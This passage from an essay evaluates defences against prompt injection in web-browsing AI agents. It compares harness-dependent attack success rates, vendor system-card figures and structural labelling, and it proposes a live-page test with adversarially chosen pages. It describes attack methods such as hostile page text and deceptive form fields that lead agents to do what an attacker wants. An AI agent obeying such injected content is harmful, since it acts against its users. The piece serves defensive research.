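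Both kinds of count come from collections that lack most pages behind logins, yet Comet's users sent about 41% of their requests to such pages. The counts of page structure are more likely to hold there than the counts of hostile content. A company's developers probably build its account pages with the same components as its public ones, but the strangers who write to Alice's inbox are not the people who post on public pages.

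Villa and Tan give several reasons to expect structural cues to last. Designers put headings before the content they describe, and accessibility standards call for the same order. Developers who build pages from reusable components usually give the wrappers descriptive names, and search engines reward clear structure. These habits are weaker on sites like Booking, where software generates the class names. No comparable conventions or incentives constrain someone writing a hostile review.

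Attackers can choose their pages in both cases, though against Prismata they need a weak page that also has a button that is useful to them. The structural rate therefore supports only the conclusion that the design's protection is missing in few places on public sites like those sampled.

### Earlier failures outside the laboratory

Security researchers have made this kind of inference before. The earlier results below do not concern web agents, but they show how an impressive closed test can mislead.

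Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used the machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers kept publishing. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity like its training examples than at finding new attacks, and that network traffic varies far more than researchers expect. The standard public test datasets were also about ten years old by then. Mahoney and Chan had shown in 2003 that in one of them, a counter in each packet was 126 or 253 in some of the hostile traffic and almost always 127 or 254 in the background traffic. A detector could score well by learning this quirk of the simulation.

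In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each.

Website fingerprinting is an attack on Tor, a network that hides which sites people visit. An eavesdropper tries to recognise a site from the size and timing of its encrypted traffic. In 2018, Sirinam and colleagues reported 98% accuracy on 95 sites in a closed-world test, where the user can visit only sites the attacker has trained on. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) then used genuine Tor traffic, in which people could visit anything. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites, but below 80% with 25. The attack still worked on real traffic, but for far fewer sites than the earlier results suggested.

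Malware classifiers tend to perform worse on apps newer than their training data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *TESSERACT* that researchers had inflated their scores by training on apps newer than the ones in the test and by including too much malware. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained an Android classifier on one year of apps and saw its score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 (where 1 is perfect) within six months. They had analysts label a selection of new apps and retrained the classifier regularly, which kept its performance much steadier over seven years.

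These precedents give more reason to doubt counts of hostile content than counts of page structure. The intrusion detectors and malware classifiers were built to recognise an opponent's behaviour, which the opponent could change, while Prismata's labelling model is meant to recognise how honest developers build pages. The model could still have learned some peculiarity of the pages used to develop it, or its designers could have tuned its instructions to one.

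### A detector that flagged example.com

A browser extension from November 2026 has already had this problem. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel, 2026) describes the extension's small security model, which runs on the user's own computer and uses yes-or-no questions to check each page for phishing, hidden cryptocurrency mining and similar threats. It doesn't check for prompt injection, so its error rates don't apply to the defences discussed here, but the way it failed is still relevant.

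In a test on eight synthetic sites, the system gave the right verdict on five of the six threats and both harmless sites. It was then tried on eleven public pages, ten of which loaded. Six of those received a red verdict, including a Wikipedia article on security and example.com, a one-paragraph placeholder page. None of the six verdicts came from the question that fitted the page. The main cause was a question about whether the page loads executable code from an external server, which is true of a large part of the web.

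The team traced the errors by changing one detail at a time.

| Detail of the synthetic site | Model's probability of a threat, as tested | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mining script with comments calling it harmless; comments removed | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Harmless advertising script on the site's own host; host renamed | 0.437 | 0.934 |

An alarm requires a probability of 0.5, so the harmless news page had passed only because its advertisements came from the same host name as the page. This is much like the packet counter in the old intrusion data. Repeating the test would not have revealed this dependence on the host name, because the extension returned the same verdicts in both runs and in two browsers.

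Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena and argue that its sites are close to the live web because they run production software filled with realistic data. This is a fair description of the markup. But a standard installation of a shop or forum probably has fewer advertising scripts and outside widgets than a commercial site, and a labelling model has to attribute those parts correctly. Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel needed only eleven real pages to find their problem, so the lack of a similar trial for Prismata is harder to excuse.

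### The same model in different software

An agent's risk could change when its maker updates the software around the model, even if the pages stayed the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, call this software the harness. It interprets the user's goal, decides what part of the page to show the model, organises planning and turns decisions into clicks. They ran six open-source configurations with seven models each, along with two commercial agents.

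In most security tests, an attack may fail because the agent resisted it or because the agent couldn't operate the page, and the result doesn't show which. For each attack task, they therefore also built a harmless task that needs the same clicks and typing. They excluded cases where the agent failed both.

attack success rate = successful attacks / (successful attacks + attacks that failed although the agent could do the harmless twin)

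| Agent | Success of injected instructions | Success of deceptive page design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use, reading screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use, reading text | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The open-source rows combine results from all seven models. With GPT-4o in every harness, Agent-E resisted 84% of all attacks, including harmful requests from users, and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. Injected instructions succeeded about five times as often in Skyvern 2.0 as in the earlier version. Version 2.0 divides the planning among several roles and uses a language model to choose the final operations. It was also the best of the six at completing tasks, so a developer who looked only at task completion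 would have considered it an improvement.

Some of the tasks contained no hostile wording, so a search for hostile text would miss them. In one, a credit-card field appeared on a page for choosing courses, and an agent might fill it in as part of the form. The text version of Browser Use did what the attacker wanted in 41% of the deceptive-design tasks without added wording and in 36% of those with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack phrases sometimes make the model more cautious.

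The pages came from earlier benchmarks, and the commercial agents used small default models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the rates are a poor guide to how the best current products would perform. The comparison between harnesses is more likely to remain valid. It gives some support to enforced limits, because filtering what the agent perceives and tying its plans to the user's goal each improved resistance to hostile pages.

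Villa and Tan's evaluation doesn't include harmless versions of its attacks for comparison. Their undefended agent completed about 30% of its ordinary tasks and carried out one of the 42 WASP attacks. Some of the other 41 may have failed because the agent couldn't navigate to the account settings.

### What do the companies report?

Anthropic's newest attack success rates are far lower than the 11.2% it reported for Claude for Chrome in 2025. The Decoder, citing the company's system card, reports that no attack on a browser agent using Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that point on an external test of indirect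 prompt injection.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

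The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from that model's system card, are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate. They also suggest that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached about 86% after ten attempts. It was still below 79% after 200, so some attacks must have succeeded within a few attempts while others almost never worked. An attacker who can identify the easier scenarios will do much better than the average for one attempt.

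By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that bound applies only to scenarios like those tested. The result is still a big change from a year earlier, when the case for a defence outside the model could rest on how easily attacks on browser agents succeeded. With a model like Opus 5, that case depends more on rare failures, on attacks nobody has tried yet, and on the many products that run cheaper models.

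The results for other companies' agents come from different attacks, attempt limits and definitions of success, so they shouldn't be used to rank the companies. Perplexity's researchers and their colleagues found success rates of 0.5% to 4.0% across seven agents, using injections from real pages. The 14.3% for Google's agent comes from outside testers. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

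### Is measured structure enough?

Villa and Tan argue from the number of websites. Common Crawl's April 2026 archive had pages from 35.4 million registered domains, and very few of their owners will ever mark which text comes from strangers. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules for each site they labelled. If each site took one working day (an invented figure), labelling 10,000 would take about 45 person-years, and redesigns would keep undoing the work. People will send agents to unlabelled sites anyway, and there the realistic alternative to an imperfect defence is the model's own resistance to attack.

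Villa and Tan also point out that spam filters and web firewalls are worth having even though they work from imperfect signals. Their own design offers more assurance than a filter does, because ordinary code enforces its limits and the gate's guarantee doesn't depend on any sample.

People who accept only guarantees object to relying on counts that show exceptions are rare, since an attacker needs just one suitable page. A defence that could recognise its exceptions would be much better than one whose exceptions are only known to be rare. Prismata can't reliably tell when a cue is missing, and so can't switch to stricter rules, because a stranger's text in an unmarked box looks like the developer's.

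Yet these guarantees also hold only for pages that someone has prepared properly. Masking works only if someone has marked every piece of untrusted content, and Baya needs a correct set of operations for each site. A person can check this preparation before the agent uses the site, while Prismata assesses a site when the agent arrives.

Both sides could accept this description and still disagree about how much an attacker gains by choosing the page. Nobody has measured that gain, although it could be measured.

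### A test that could settle it

The test would run a finished defence on live pages that its designers had never used. An agent company would supply the mix of sites and page types that its users visit, including email, documents and social media. Researchers would draw 3,000 pages from that mix, one per site. They would access private services through test accounts filled with invented messages, so no real correspondence would be involved.

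Researchers could test a defence on live sites without posting anything hostile in public. The Cornell Tech team altered search results before they reached the agent, and software could likewise add the attack to the browser's copy of a page. It should add text only where a stranger could post it. The researchers could check this by posting harmless text from one test account and viewing it from another, which would show what length and formatting the site allows. The software would record any forbidden action the defence let through and stop it before it reached the site.

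The first group of attacks would go on the 3,000 random pages. For the second, adversaries who know the defence would search a pool of 100,000 pages from the same mix and choose 300. They should be able to revise their attack text after each failure and be paid for each success. Anthropic has some experience with this kind of recruitment, since the table of contents of one of its system cards includes a "live bug bounty across surfaces".

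Suppose that the 1.7% rate of weak pages carries over, that attacks on those pages work half the time, and that attacks on other pages never work. The random group would produce about 25 successes in 3,000 attacks, or 0.8%. Adversaries who found enough weak pages would produce about 150 in 300, or 50%. The ratio of the two success rates, about 60, would directly measure how much adversaries gain by choosing the page.

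| Random pages | Pages chosen by adversaries | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Few successes | Few successes | The structural argument holds against attackers of this skill |
| Few successes | Many successes | Weak pages are rare, but attackers can find them |
| Many successes | Many successes | The corpus results don't carry over, or ordinary labelling mistakes matter more than missing cues |
| Many successes | Few successes | The adversaries searched badly, and the test needs better ones |

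Finding no successes would put the random rate below 0.1% and the adversaries' rate below 1%. The 1% limit would apply only to adversaries with similar skill, time and money.

A very resistant model could make any defence look good. The researchers should therefore run each attack on an agent with a strong model, on one with a cheap model, and on a simple program that always tries to do what the attacker wants. Because the program can't be more or less easily fooled, its results would show only whether the defence stopped the action. Harmless twins of the attacks, as in the harness study, would show whether the two agents with models were able to carry out the action.

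People would hand-label every page where an attack succeeded, plus perhaps 200 others chosen at random. If nearly all the successes came from positions without a cue, Villa and Tan's account of their defence would be right, and developers would know which pages to repair. Successes elsewhere would point to ordinary mistakes by the labelling model.

The test should also measure, on the same pages, how often the defence blocks steps that users need. Villa and Tan's method does this by replaying each step of tasks that an agent completed without the defence and checking whether the defence would have blocked it. Recordings of people doing real errands on the sampled sites would be even better. Running the whole test again six months later, with the defence unchanged, would show how quickly the result goes out of date.
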